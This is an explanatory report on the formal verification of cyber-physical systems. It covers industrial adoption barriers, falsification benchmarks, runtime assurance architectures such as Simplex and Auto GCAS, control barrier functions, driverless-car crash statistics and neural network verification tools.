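Toyota and researchers at Berkeley tried to extract requirements from simulations. An engineer supplies a template, such as "the pressure settles within a certain time", and a program fills in the number from simulated runs. It then searches for a run that breaks the proposed requirement and adjusts the number if it finds one. Sanjit Seshia, one of the researchers, told the roundtable about an engineer who thought one of these requirements was wrong. It turned out to reflect a bug in a large Simulink model. The program had inferred the requirement from the model's actual behavior, so finding the bug depended on the engineer's knowledge of how the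 system ought to behave.

### Proofs about the wrong machine

Even if a tool can read the model and the requirement is correct, the real machine may differ from the model. The rule proved for the car and the wall makes a car travelling at 20 metres per second brake once the wall is less than 42.8 metres away. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at that distance hits the wall at about 27 kilometres per hour.

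An engine is much harder to model than a brake. Kapinski and colleagues describe mechanical, hydraulic, thermal, electrical and chemical processes that affect one another and that engineers have to model on a tight schedule. The engineers choose a level of detail that suits the task. A model that is good enough for tuning a controller may leave out behaviour that matters for safety.

Simplifying a model for a verification tool introduces another gap. Engineers often reduce a model with many variables to a smaller one that behaves similarly. Han and Krogh warn that a property proved for the smaller model may be false for the original. They developed a way to bound the difference between the two models and include it in the reachability computation. This makes the proof valid for the original model, but only measurements can show how closely that model matches the machine. Engineers can take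 only finitely many measurements, so this part of the argument has the same weakness as testing.

Sayan Mitra, who develops verification tools at the University of Illinois, was more pessimistic at the roundtable. He said that some physical components may be impossible to represent as differential equations or hybrid automata, and that engineers will have to rely on statistical methods for them.

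### Tools that need experts

Industrial software widely uses floating-point numbers, and many verification tools handle them badly or not at all. VCC, the main tool in Scania's studies of C code, did not support floating-point numbers, which was another reason the torque-loss proof failed.

Rockwell Collins ran into this limit on a program that calculates commands for the six control surfaces of an unmanned aircraft. The program does repeated matrix arithmetic on floating-point numbers, much of it nonlinear. The team converted the numbers to integers, which lost precision and made the method unsound. They also had to split the program into small pieces and prove by hand that the pieces worked together. The analysis found five design errors but could not guarantee that no others remained. Miller doubts that product developers would have time to learn these techniques, although the company's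 engineers could learn to use a model checker for simple logic with a couple of days' training and some continuing help.

Small choices can make a proof impractical, and an engineer has to know the tool well to predict which ones will. VCC checked Scania's annotated steering module in 165 seconds. When the team tried merging a few functions into the code that called them, to avoid writing a separate specification for each, some runs failed to finish within hours. An inexperienced user can also write an annotation that describes the wrong behaviour and then prove that the code has it.

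Few companies have engineers with the knowledge that formal verification requires. Most of Scania's embedded-software developers had studied mechanical engineering, electrical engineering or physics, and learned programming from colleagues. Managers generally liked the idea of formal verification but underestimated how much skill and effort it needed.

Verification does get faster with practice. Rockwell Collins' first major trial, in 1993 and 1994, was on the microcode of the AAMP5 processor. The whole project took 308 hours per instruction proved correct. The next processor, the AAMP-FV, took about 38 hours per instruction.

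Part of this drop comes from how the company calculated the figures. The AAMP5 team spent two thirds of its hours writing specifications, which covered 108 instructions at the programmer's level, but the team proved only 11 of those instructions correct. The proofs alone took about 73 hours each. The AAMP-FV was also a simpler processor, designed to be easy to verify, and many of its 57 proofs were similar. Even so, the team could reuse its earlier work, and the processor's designers had learned to write the specifications themselves, which Miller found cheaper than teaching a verification expert how the processor worked.

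### Designs that change faster than proofs

Scania changes some part of its vehicles every week, usually the software. It sells everything from city buses to mining trucks as variants of a single product line, so a requirement may need a different version for each configuration. Most of the code is old and wasn't written to be formally verified, so the company would have to rewrite much of it before its tools could verify it.

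Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove software correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twelve people mentioned the difficulty of keeping proofs up to date. Eight complained that a slight change to a definition or program could break seemingly unrelated proofs. Interviewees recommended starting verification early, while the design is still easy to change, but they also preferred to verify code that had stopped changing, and a project can't fully do both.

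Rockwell Collins avoided the conflict on the cockpit display system because its tools were fully automatic, so developers could translate the latest design in minutes and then recheck the same properties. This is seldom possible for hybrid systems. If an engineer adjusts a controller, the tool has to compute new reachable sets, and its old settings may no longer work. A proof that uses symbols instead of specific numbers can still hold after such adjustments, as the one for the car and the wall does, but it has to change if the engineer adds a mode or a sensor.

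Plant models also change. Kapinski and colleagues note that the requirements and physical parameters of a complex system often change during development.

### Tests that companies have already paid for

Car makers follow a safety standard called ISO 26262, which recommends formal verification for the most critical functions but does not require it. Nyberg and colleagues explain that a manager therefore needs another reason to hire specialists, such as evidence that proofs would be cheaper or faster than testing. Scania's studies did not provide that evidence. Advocates also struggled to cite competitors as examples, because formal verification was not yet normal practice in the industry.

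Aerospace has similar problems even though regulators there have gone further. Davis (2013), in *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, interviewed 31 people from nine American organisations, including NASA, Boeing and the FAA. Interviewees commented seven times that decision makers saw no advantage in formal methods over testing, four times that certification gave no credit for them, and three times that the authorities were reluctant to change. Davis presented these results two years after the supplement to the aviation software standard had set out how proofs could count towards certification. Regulators still needed training to judge a proof, and companies were unsure whether their tools would be acceptable.

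When a certifier does want a proof, a company may accept a high cost. In 2005 Rockwell Collins obtained a US security certificate for its AAMP7G processor, which can handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time. The certificate was based largely on a proof that the processor keeps the two separate. Reviewers from the National Security Agency compared the formal model with every line of the trusted microcode. Miller says this was probably the company's most expensive verification project, and also one of its most important, because several later products depended on it.

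Rockwell Collins also compared model checking with testing on the software that manages backup components in an unmanned aircraft. The model-checking team found 12 errors. A separate testing team spent almost 50% more time and found none. Miller cautions, however, that the testing was not comprehensive. Lockheed Martin's engineers judged that none of the 12 errors could affect flight safety, and three came from requirements that nobody had implemented yet.

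Miller says a company that adopts formal verification still needs tests to show that the finished product works on its real hardware. Changing the development process is also expensive, because hundreds of engineers may have trained on the existing tools, which the certification authorities have already accepted.

Chip makers had a stronger reason to adopt formal verification. Michael and colleagues recall that Intel took a charge of $475 million to replace Pentium processors that had a faulty division unit. Klaus Havelund of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told their roundtable that companies can usually fix software with an update, even on a spacecraft millions of miles away, so mistakes seem less serious. Scania, for example, can update its trucks over the air. Havelund thinks attitudes may change as software takes control of more cars and other machines that can kill people.

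### Which obstacles matter most?

Survey respondents cited a lack of knowledge more often than a lack of computing power, but roundtable experts are more divided. In Davis's interviews, 27 of 120 comments were about education and only seven were about the need to handle larger systems. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, an account of the same survey, ranks tools second and the industrial environment (contracts, schedules and changes of staff) third. Brugger and colleagues found that 19 of 29 interviewees considered the need for expertise an obstacle, and 16 had concerns about performance.

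Poor informal requirements were the only obstacle that Nyberg and colleagues recorded for every method they tried at Scania. Of the roundtable's seven experts, Åkesson and Havelund put the difficulty of verifying large systems first, and Åkesson added ease of use. Mitra wanted open, standard development tools. Two others were most concerned about specifying or verifying machine-learning components.

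The practitioner surveys rarely mention uncertainty in the plant model, but this is weak evidence about its importance, because most of the people interviewed were proving properties of software, where they could inspect the code itself.

Better algorithms would help with almost all of these obstacles, though they would seldom remove one completely:

| Obstacle | What better algorithms could do | What would remain |
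|---|---|---|
| Unreadable models | Translate diagrams and handle tables and delays | Components with unknown behaviour |
| Poor requirements | Find contradictions and suggest precise versions | Deciding what the system should do |
| Uncertain plant | Bound the error from simplifying a model | Measuring the real machine |
| Need for experts | Choose settings and complete more proofs | Understanding what a proof covers |
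| Changing designs | Repair or repeat proofs automatically | Deciding whether the old requirements still apply |
| Certification and testing costs | Make proofs cheaper | Regulators' decisions and tests on real hardware |

It is less clear whether the growth of computation with the number of variables is a fundamental limit. Oleg Sokolsky of the University of Pennsylvania told the roundtable that it is, and that engineers should design systems to be easier to verify. Better algorithms have made some large problems manageable, such as those involving linear systems that never switch, but nobody has shown that they will do so for every kind of system.

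### Is adoption growing?

Miller argues that formal methods have already succeeded in industry but that people haven't noticed. Companies now sell or use these methods under names such as model-based development, and have less reason than academics to publicise their results.

Some evidence suggests that the use of formal methods has grown. In Davis's survey, 18 of 31 people said their organisation had increased its use over the previous five years, and only two reported a decrease. But Davis chose organisations and people with a known interest in the subject, and 11 of the 31 worked for Rockwell Collins. The survey also counted static code analysis, which is much easier than proving a physical system safe. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed professionals in Europe and North America and found that more of them intended to use formal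 methods in industry. This is weaker evidence than a count of actual projects, because people don't always do what they intend.

Large software companies provide better evidence. Mitra told the roundtable that Google runs static analysis on two billion lines of code, and that Amazon's developers write formal specifications and proofs for the software that starts computers and separates customers' programs. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft and Huawei also use formal methods in general software development.

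Chiari and colleagues also interviewed seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool for designing and verifying embedded software. Its users include Philips and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Four of the seven said it handled large systems well. They split up components that were too complex to verify, and one engineer said the resulting parts took only minutes to verify. All seven thought formal methods helped them bring products to market sooner. One said the main problem was knowing whether he was "modelling the right thing". The tool's vendor selected the interviewees, so they may have been unusually satisfied.

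Some of this experience should carry over to physical systems. Amazon's developers could write specifications in the same programming language as their code, and Mitra said that this convenience outweighed the loss of expressive power. Engineers who work in Simulink would probably benefit from the same approach, as those at Rockwell Collins did.

Splitting a system into parts carries over less well from software to physical systems. In Chiari and colleagues' example of a car's cruise control, Dezyne can prove within seconds that the controller never keeps the throttle active while the driver is pressing a pedal. But the algorithm that adjusts the throttle to hold the car's speed is outside the Dezyne model, and somebody else has to make sure it meets the model's assumptions. Software components exchange messages at definite moments, while a car's engine, speed and road affect one another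 continuously.

Accounts specific to physical systems report slower progress. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli reviewed hybrid methods for cars and found some successful applications, but judged the methods not yet mature enough for general use in the industry. Pike wrote in *Pervasive Formal Verification in Control System Design*, prepared for a 2011 panel at the verification conference FMCAD, that industry's use of these advances was "still in its infancy", especially compared with chip design. Five years later, Kapinski and colleagues wrote that no mature tool could verify detailed industrial models that included plant behaviour such as engine dynamics.

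Rockwell Collins' advice for getting a design through a model checker helps explain the difference. Miller suggests moving comparisons between numbers and thresholds out of the part to be verified, and feeding in only the results. For a thermostat, this would replace the temperature with a yes-or-no signal for "too cold". A model checker could then prove that the heater comes on whenever the signal is "yes", but not that the room stays above 15 degrees, because the model would no longer contain the temperature.

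## What did engineers use instead of full proofs?

When engineers could not prove a whole design safe, they searched for failures in simulation, added a simple safeguard that could override the main controller, or counted accidents after the system went into service. A safeguard can be proved safe separately, with a much smaller proof than the whole design would need. Searches and accident counts provide evidence of safety but cannot prove it.

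### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification uses simulation in a directed search for a run that breaks a requirement. The tool only needs to run the model, so Toyota's engineers favoured falsification for designs that verification tools could not read.

The tool directs its search by measuring how close each run came to failing. To get this measure, engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Each formula defines a number called the robustness, the margin by which a run meets the requirement. A negative number means the run breaks it.

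*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from the falsification category of the yearly ARCH-COMP competition. One model in the category is a car with an automatic gearbox. Its inputs are the accelerator and brake positions over time, and one requirement is that the speed v stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is the smallest value of 120 − v during that time.

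Suppose the car reaches 90 in the first run, which gives a robustness of 30. An optimiser changes the pedal positions and simulates again, looking for a lower robustness. A run that reaches 112 has a robustness of 8, so the optimiser tries more inputs like that one. A run that reaches 121 has a robustness of −1 and is a counterexample.

The margin for a more complicated requirement is calculated from the margins of its parts. "Always" takes the smallest margin over a period, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If p then q" is treated as "not p, or q".

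These rules can mislead the optimiser when a requirement combines quantities with different scales. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 and the car reaches 40 in the first four seconds. The requirement holds because the engine exceeded its limit. The engine's margin is 200 and the speed's is −5, so the robustness is 200. If the car reaches 60 instead, the robustness is still 200, so the value gives the optimiser no information about the speed. The tool ForeSee deals with this by working on one part of the formula at a time.

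Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011) are two early tools of this kind, and five of the eight tools in the 2026 competition use or descend from one of them. Jin and colleagues reported that both had already been successful in the car industry. In 2014, Toyota engineers published a model of an engine fuel controller as a challenge for verification tools, and the competition still uses it.

Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. These are some results for inputs in a fixed format, with the average number of simulations per successful attempt in brackets:

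| Requirement | Random inputs | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (473) | 10 of 10 (1) |
| Toyota's fuel mixture is accurate from 1 to 5 seconds after a sharp throttle change | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (2.5) | 10 of 10 (1.3) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 of 10 (48) | 10 of 10 (40) | 10 of 10 (161) |

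GLLMPro uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, to generate inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the signal names and the results so far. The first input the model generated broke the speed limit every time. The names "throttle" and "brake" probably helped, since the obvious way to break a speed limit is to press the accelerator and leave the brake alone. The model had no such advantage with the fourth-gear requirement, where it needed more simulations than random search.

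An unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that a system is safe. The random search on the speed limit tried 15,000 inputs without finding a failure. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which here is one random input in 5,000. But this bound applies only to random inputs, and drivers do not press pedals at random. Many hold the accelerator down for 20 seconds when they join a motorway.

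A falsification tool can therefore prove only that failures exist. A counterexample is an actual run of the model, so it cannot be a false alarm of the kind over-approximation produces, and anyone can check it by repeating the simulation. Khandait and colleagues checked counterexamples this way for most of the benchmarks. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have missed a failure. In 2026 no tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser with a neural network controller, and nobody knows which explanation is right.

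When a search finds no failures, a method called Part-X can still estimate what share of all possible inputs would cause one, with an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. For the steam condenser with inputs in the fixed format, that limit was 0.0027 per cent. However, the estimate relies on a statistical model of what happens between the simulated points. For a requirement about the gap between two cars in a line of five, Part-X found no failures and gave an upper limit of zero, while ForeSee and another tool each found failures in eight of ten attempts. Jin and colleagues had listed stronger guarantees for falsification as an open problem, and these results suggest that it still is.

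### A simple backup for a complicated controller

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller when safety is at risk. Lui Sha described its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

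*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting method is correct but cannot prove the same about a faster, more complicated one. The system lets the fast method rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast method takes too long, the system uses the slow one, so the output is always correct, however many mistakes the fast method contains.

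A controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex checks something easier, which is whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command takes effect. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the set of states from which the backup can always do this the recovery region. The monitor repeats three steps:

1. Predict where the system will be after one control step if it follows the main controller's command.
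2. If that state is inside the recovery region, let the command through.
3. Otherwise, use the backup's command.

If the system starts inside the recovery region, it stays safe whatever the main controller does. The monitor lets through only commands that it has checked will keep the system in the region, and the backup has been proved to keep it there too. The inequality for the car and the wall in the section on theorem provers is one such switching condition. At 20 metres per second, the car may accelerate until the wall is 42.8 metres away, and then it must brake.

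Only the backup, the monitor and the parts that connect them need a proof. According to Sha, engineers must show that faults in the complicated software cannot corrupt the backup or the monitor, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have decided to consider. The main controller can be a neural network, a human pilot or software that changes every week. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof does not get harder as the main controller gets more complicated, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller. This avoids one of Scania's main difficulties. The gatekeeper in some proposals for guaranteed safe AI is similar to this monitor.

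The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. If the main controller is bad, the backup will keep interrupting it, and a car whose backup action is braking may never arrive. The guarantee also depends on the model of the vehicle and on the sensors the monitor uses to locate it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea to perception in self-driving cars by running a simple, checkable obstacle detector alongside a neural network.

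### Finding the recovery region

Engineers can compute the recovery region in advance, but as with other reachability problems, this is difficult in high dimensions. They usually approximate the region with a simple shape that fits inside it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes using a fixed ellipsoid. A small computer can quickly check whether the system's state is inside the ellipsoid, but in nonlinear systems this approximation makes the monitor intervene too early.

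The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre while the system runs. At each step the monitor predicts a single trajectory and checks that it stays safe and ends in a state the vehicle can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a circling path for an aeroplane. A single simulation is practical even for a system with many variables. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation also checks safety only at separate instants, and it follows one possible future unless the monitor adds a reachability computation to cover disturbances.

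Even the backup does not need a proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), because the monitor checks each plan that the backup proposes. If a new plan fails the check, the system can carry out the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, although the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The self-driving cars that checked their own plans in Munich traffic used a similar rule.

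### Runtime assurance in aircraft

The Boeing 777 used the same principle in the 1990s, before Sha's 2001 paper. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's simpler control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

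The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies runtime assurance to human pilots. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the terrain, Auto GCAS takes over and flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

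Hobbs and colleagues list the priorities of Auto GCAS's designers in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that pilots would probably do so after a single unnecessary pull-up. To find out when a pull-up would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. As a result, Auto GCAS is designed to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to avoid the ground. It also does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a system it depends on has failed.

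The published evidence for Auto GCAS comes mostly from flights. Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, reports that tests finished in 2010 with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. By the rule of 3/n, this puts the failure rate below about 0.2 per cent if the tests were typical of real use. The system went into service in 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives 12 and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

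Civil aviation has moved in the same direction. The ASTM standard F3269 covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. It allows several backups, such as one to avoid the ground and another to keep out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might enter forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost much more to develop.

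### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system can be uncomfortable to ride in because it does nothing until the last moment, then gives the backup full control. It may also switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out the machinery. Control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and others introduced in their modern form in 2014, make smaller corrections earlier.

The method uses a function h of the state that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it is not. It is closely related to a barrier certificate, with the sign reversed. An earlier version required a controller that never lets h fall, but this is far too strict. For a car approaching a wall, it would mean full braking at any distance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, instead allow h to fall at a limited rate:

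dh/dt ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the positive constant γ. (The general version replaces γh with any function of h that increases steadily and is zero when h is zero.) The larger h is, the faster it may fall, and at zero it cannot fall. If h starts positive, it stays at or above its starting value times e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

The main controller proposes a command, and a small optimisation finds the closest command that meets this condition. For most mechanical systems the condition is linear in the command, so the optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. When there is only one condition and no limit on the command, a formula gives that command directly.

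Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, travelling towards it at speed v, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/10, so a suitable choice is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at u, then h changes at the rate −v − vu/5. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

The table shows what happens if the main controller asks to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared while the car is travelling at 20 metres per second:

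| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command the car receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 | 2 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4 | −4 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

The correction starts at 68 metres and increases gradually, while the Simplex monitor applies full braking at 42.8 metres. With γ = 5, the correction would start at 45.6 metres and increase more sharply. In both cases, the condition never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver as long as h is zero or more.

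That last property depends on choosing the right h. The distance d itself would be a simpler choice, but d changes at the rate −v, which the command cannot alter instantly. Ames and colleagues describe an extension, the exponential control barrier function, that also uses the second rate of change. With one simple choice of constants, it requires u ≤ d − 2v. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, this lets the car hold its speed, even though it can stop in time only by braking fully at once. A second later the formula would require braking at about 7.4 metres per second squared, but the brakes can manage only 5, so the car hits the wall.

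An engineer therefore has to find an h that accounts for the machine's limits, and for a complicated system this is as hard as finding a barrier certificate. The engineer can search for a polynomial h with sums of squares, as in the earlier section, or define h as the smallest margin the system would have if it started a backup manoeuvre now. With the backup manoeuvre, the filter then needs the rate at which h changes in every direction, and Ames and colleagues note that this becomes difficult to calculate numerically as the number of variables grows.

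The model also has to be right. On the wet road from the previous section, the car brakes less sharply, so the stopping distance in h = d − v²/10 is too short. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the real equations differ from the model's. The method tolerates some error. If a disturbance makes h slightly negative, the same condition pushes it back towards zero, which helps if the engineer has left a buffer before the wall.

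Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method on small wheeled robots that kept to a lane and followed another robot at a safe distance. They also used it to place a simulated walking robot's feet on stepping stones.

### Counting crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, at a scale that none of the systems with hybrid-system proofs has reached. The main public evidence for its safety is statistical. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Over that distance they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

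For this comparison, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the data on human driving are annual averages.

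A smaller independent study reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute that American car insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only the kind that people would normally report to the police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles up to 2024, and Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they cover a later period and a different kind of crash. Nobody can make the same comparison for most other companies because they do not disclose how far their cars drive, according to Axios's *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

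The evidence is weaker for rarer events. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with an injury, which is enough for a reliable estimate. They imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. Even 8.8 would be an 85 per cent reduction, so the cars' advantage is clear, but its size is uncertain.

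The rule of 3/n applies again to events that have never happened. If some kind of accident had not occurred in 271 million miles, one could be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than once in about 90 million miles. American drivers have fatal crashes at close to that rate, so it would take much more driving to show that a car had, for example, a tenth as many. Commercial aviation has a far stricter limit of one in a billion flight hours for its worst failures. To show by counting that they meet it, aircraft makers would need 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for about 340 years without such a failure, so they also have to argue from the design.

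These calculations also assume that future driving will resemble past driving and that crashes are independent. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a fleet of cars that share software. An update may introduce a new fault into every car at once, and the old version's record is little help in predicting it. Waymo decides whether each version is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by tests and other evidence. It does not treat its crash statistics as showing that its cars are safe enough.

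A crash rate measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another, even if the software stays the same. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, and the human crash rates it uses leave out freeways, so the figures are weak evidence about driving in snow or on freeways. Suppose a driverless car entered a freeway section that was closed for construction and hit nothing. The crash rate would not change. Statistics from city streets could not have predicted the incident, and a formal proof could have ruled it out only if someone had thought to include closed roads in the model and the specification.

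## What happened when the controller was a neural network?

By 2026, tools could verify some control loops containing a neural network of a few hundred neurons. They could also prove limited properties of much larger networks analyzed outside a control loop. Networks that interpret camera images also lack a specification to verify against, because nobody has formally defined what such a network should detect.

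### Why networks are hard to verify

In a neural network control system, a network reads the state of the machine and calculates the command. The most common kind of neuron, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or 0 otherwise (it is "off"). Each case is linear, so if we knew which neurons were on, the whole network would reduce to a linear function that is easy to check. But each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations to check, or about 2 × 10^90.

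Many of these combinations can never occur, but no known method avoids an exponential search in every case, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ must each be 0 or 1, and one rule of the puzzle is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A neuron that computes max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if the values break this rule and 0 otherwise. To check that each input x is 0 or 1, the network can compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at those two values and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero. Verifying ReLU networks is therefore NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

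Some networks can still be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 100 networks built from random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early test was ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype that replaced its large table of scores with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the encounter, and scores five possible instructions.

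In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks, which were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle. Their program treats a neuron's weighted sum and its output as two separate variables and first solves the linear equations alone. If the two values are inconsistent, it adjusts one of them. It splits the neuron into its two cases only if the inconsistency keeps returning. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this lazy splitting as one of the optimisations that made it possible to verify the larger networks.

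The original 186 problems at first took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tool PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

These properties concern the network's scores, not the aircraft's motion. One requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value. Proving this doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart, which the earlier ACAS X proof addressed.

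### Bounds first, splits later

Most of the leading tools now calculate limits on what each neuron can output, and split only when those limits are too loose. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. It computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and outputs a − b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. (Its true maximum is 0.5.)

- With a plain range for each neuron, a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, so the output could be as high as 1.
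- With straight lines instead, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never below (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting them cancels x and gives a limit of 0.75.
- That is still too high, so the tool splits at x = 0. Below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Above 0, a equals x and b is at least x − 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5.

Carrying such lines through the layers is called bound propagation, and repeated splitting is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines the two. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest limit and runs on graphics processors (GPUs) for speed.

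### Errors that go round the loop

A control loop runs the network at every step, so an error in bounding one command carries over into the bounds on the next state and the next command. Suppose a controller tries to bring x to zero by adding −x/2 at each step, which halves x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two ranges loses the link between them, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next x. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as at the start, although the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width.

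Tools are therefore designed to preserve the link between state and command. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, bounds the network's output with linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with a Taylor model of the machine. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of the zonotopes described earlier. Both methods leave some error, which widens the next set of states. In a wider set, more neurons could be either on or off, so the next bounds are looser.

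### Results for control loops in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. No controller in them has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks.

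The following table compares three of the tools on the most informative benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with 12 variables | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Proved only for a far smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided after 95 s | No result | Proved only for half the range of starting velocities |
| Cart-pole | Proved in 227 s for a smaller starting set | Undecided | No result |
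| Navigation, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, trained for verifiability | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |

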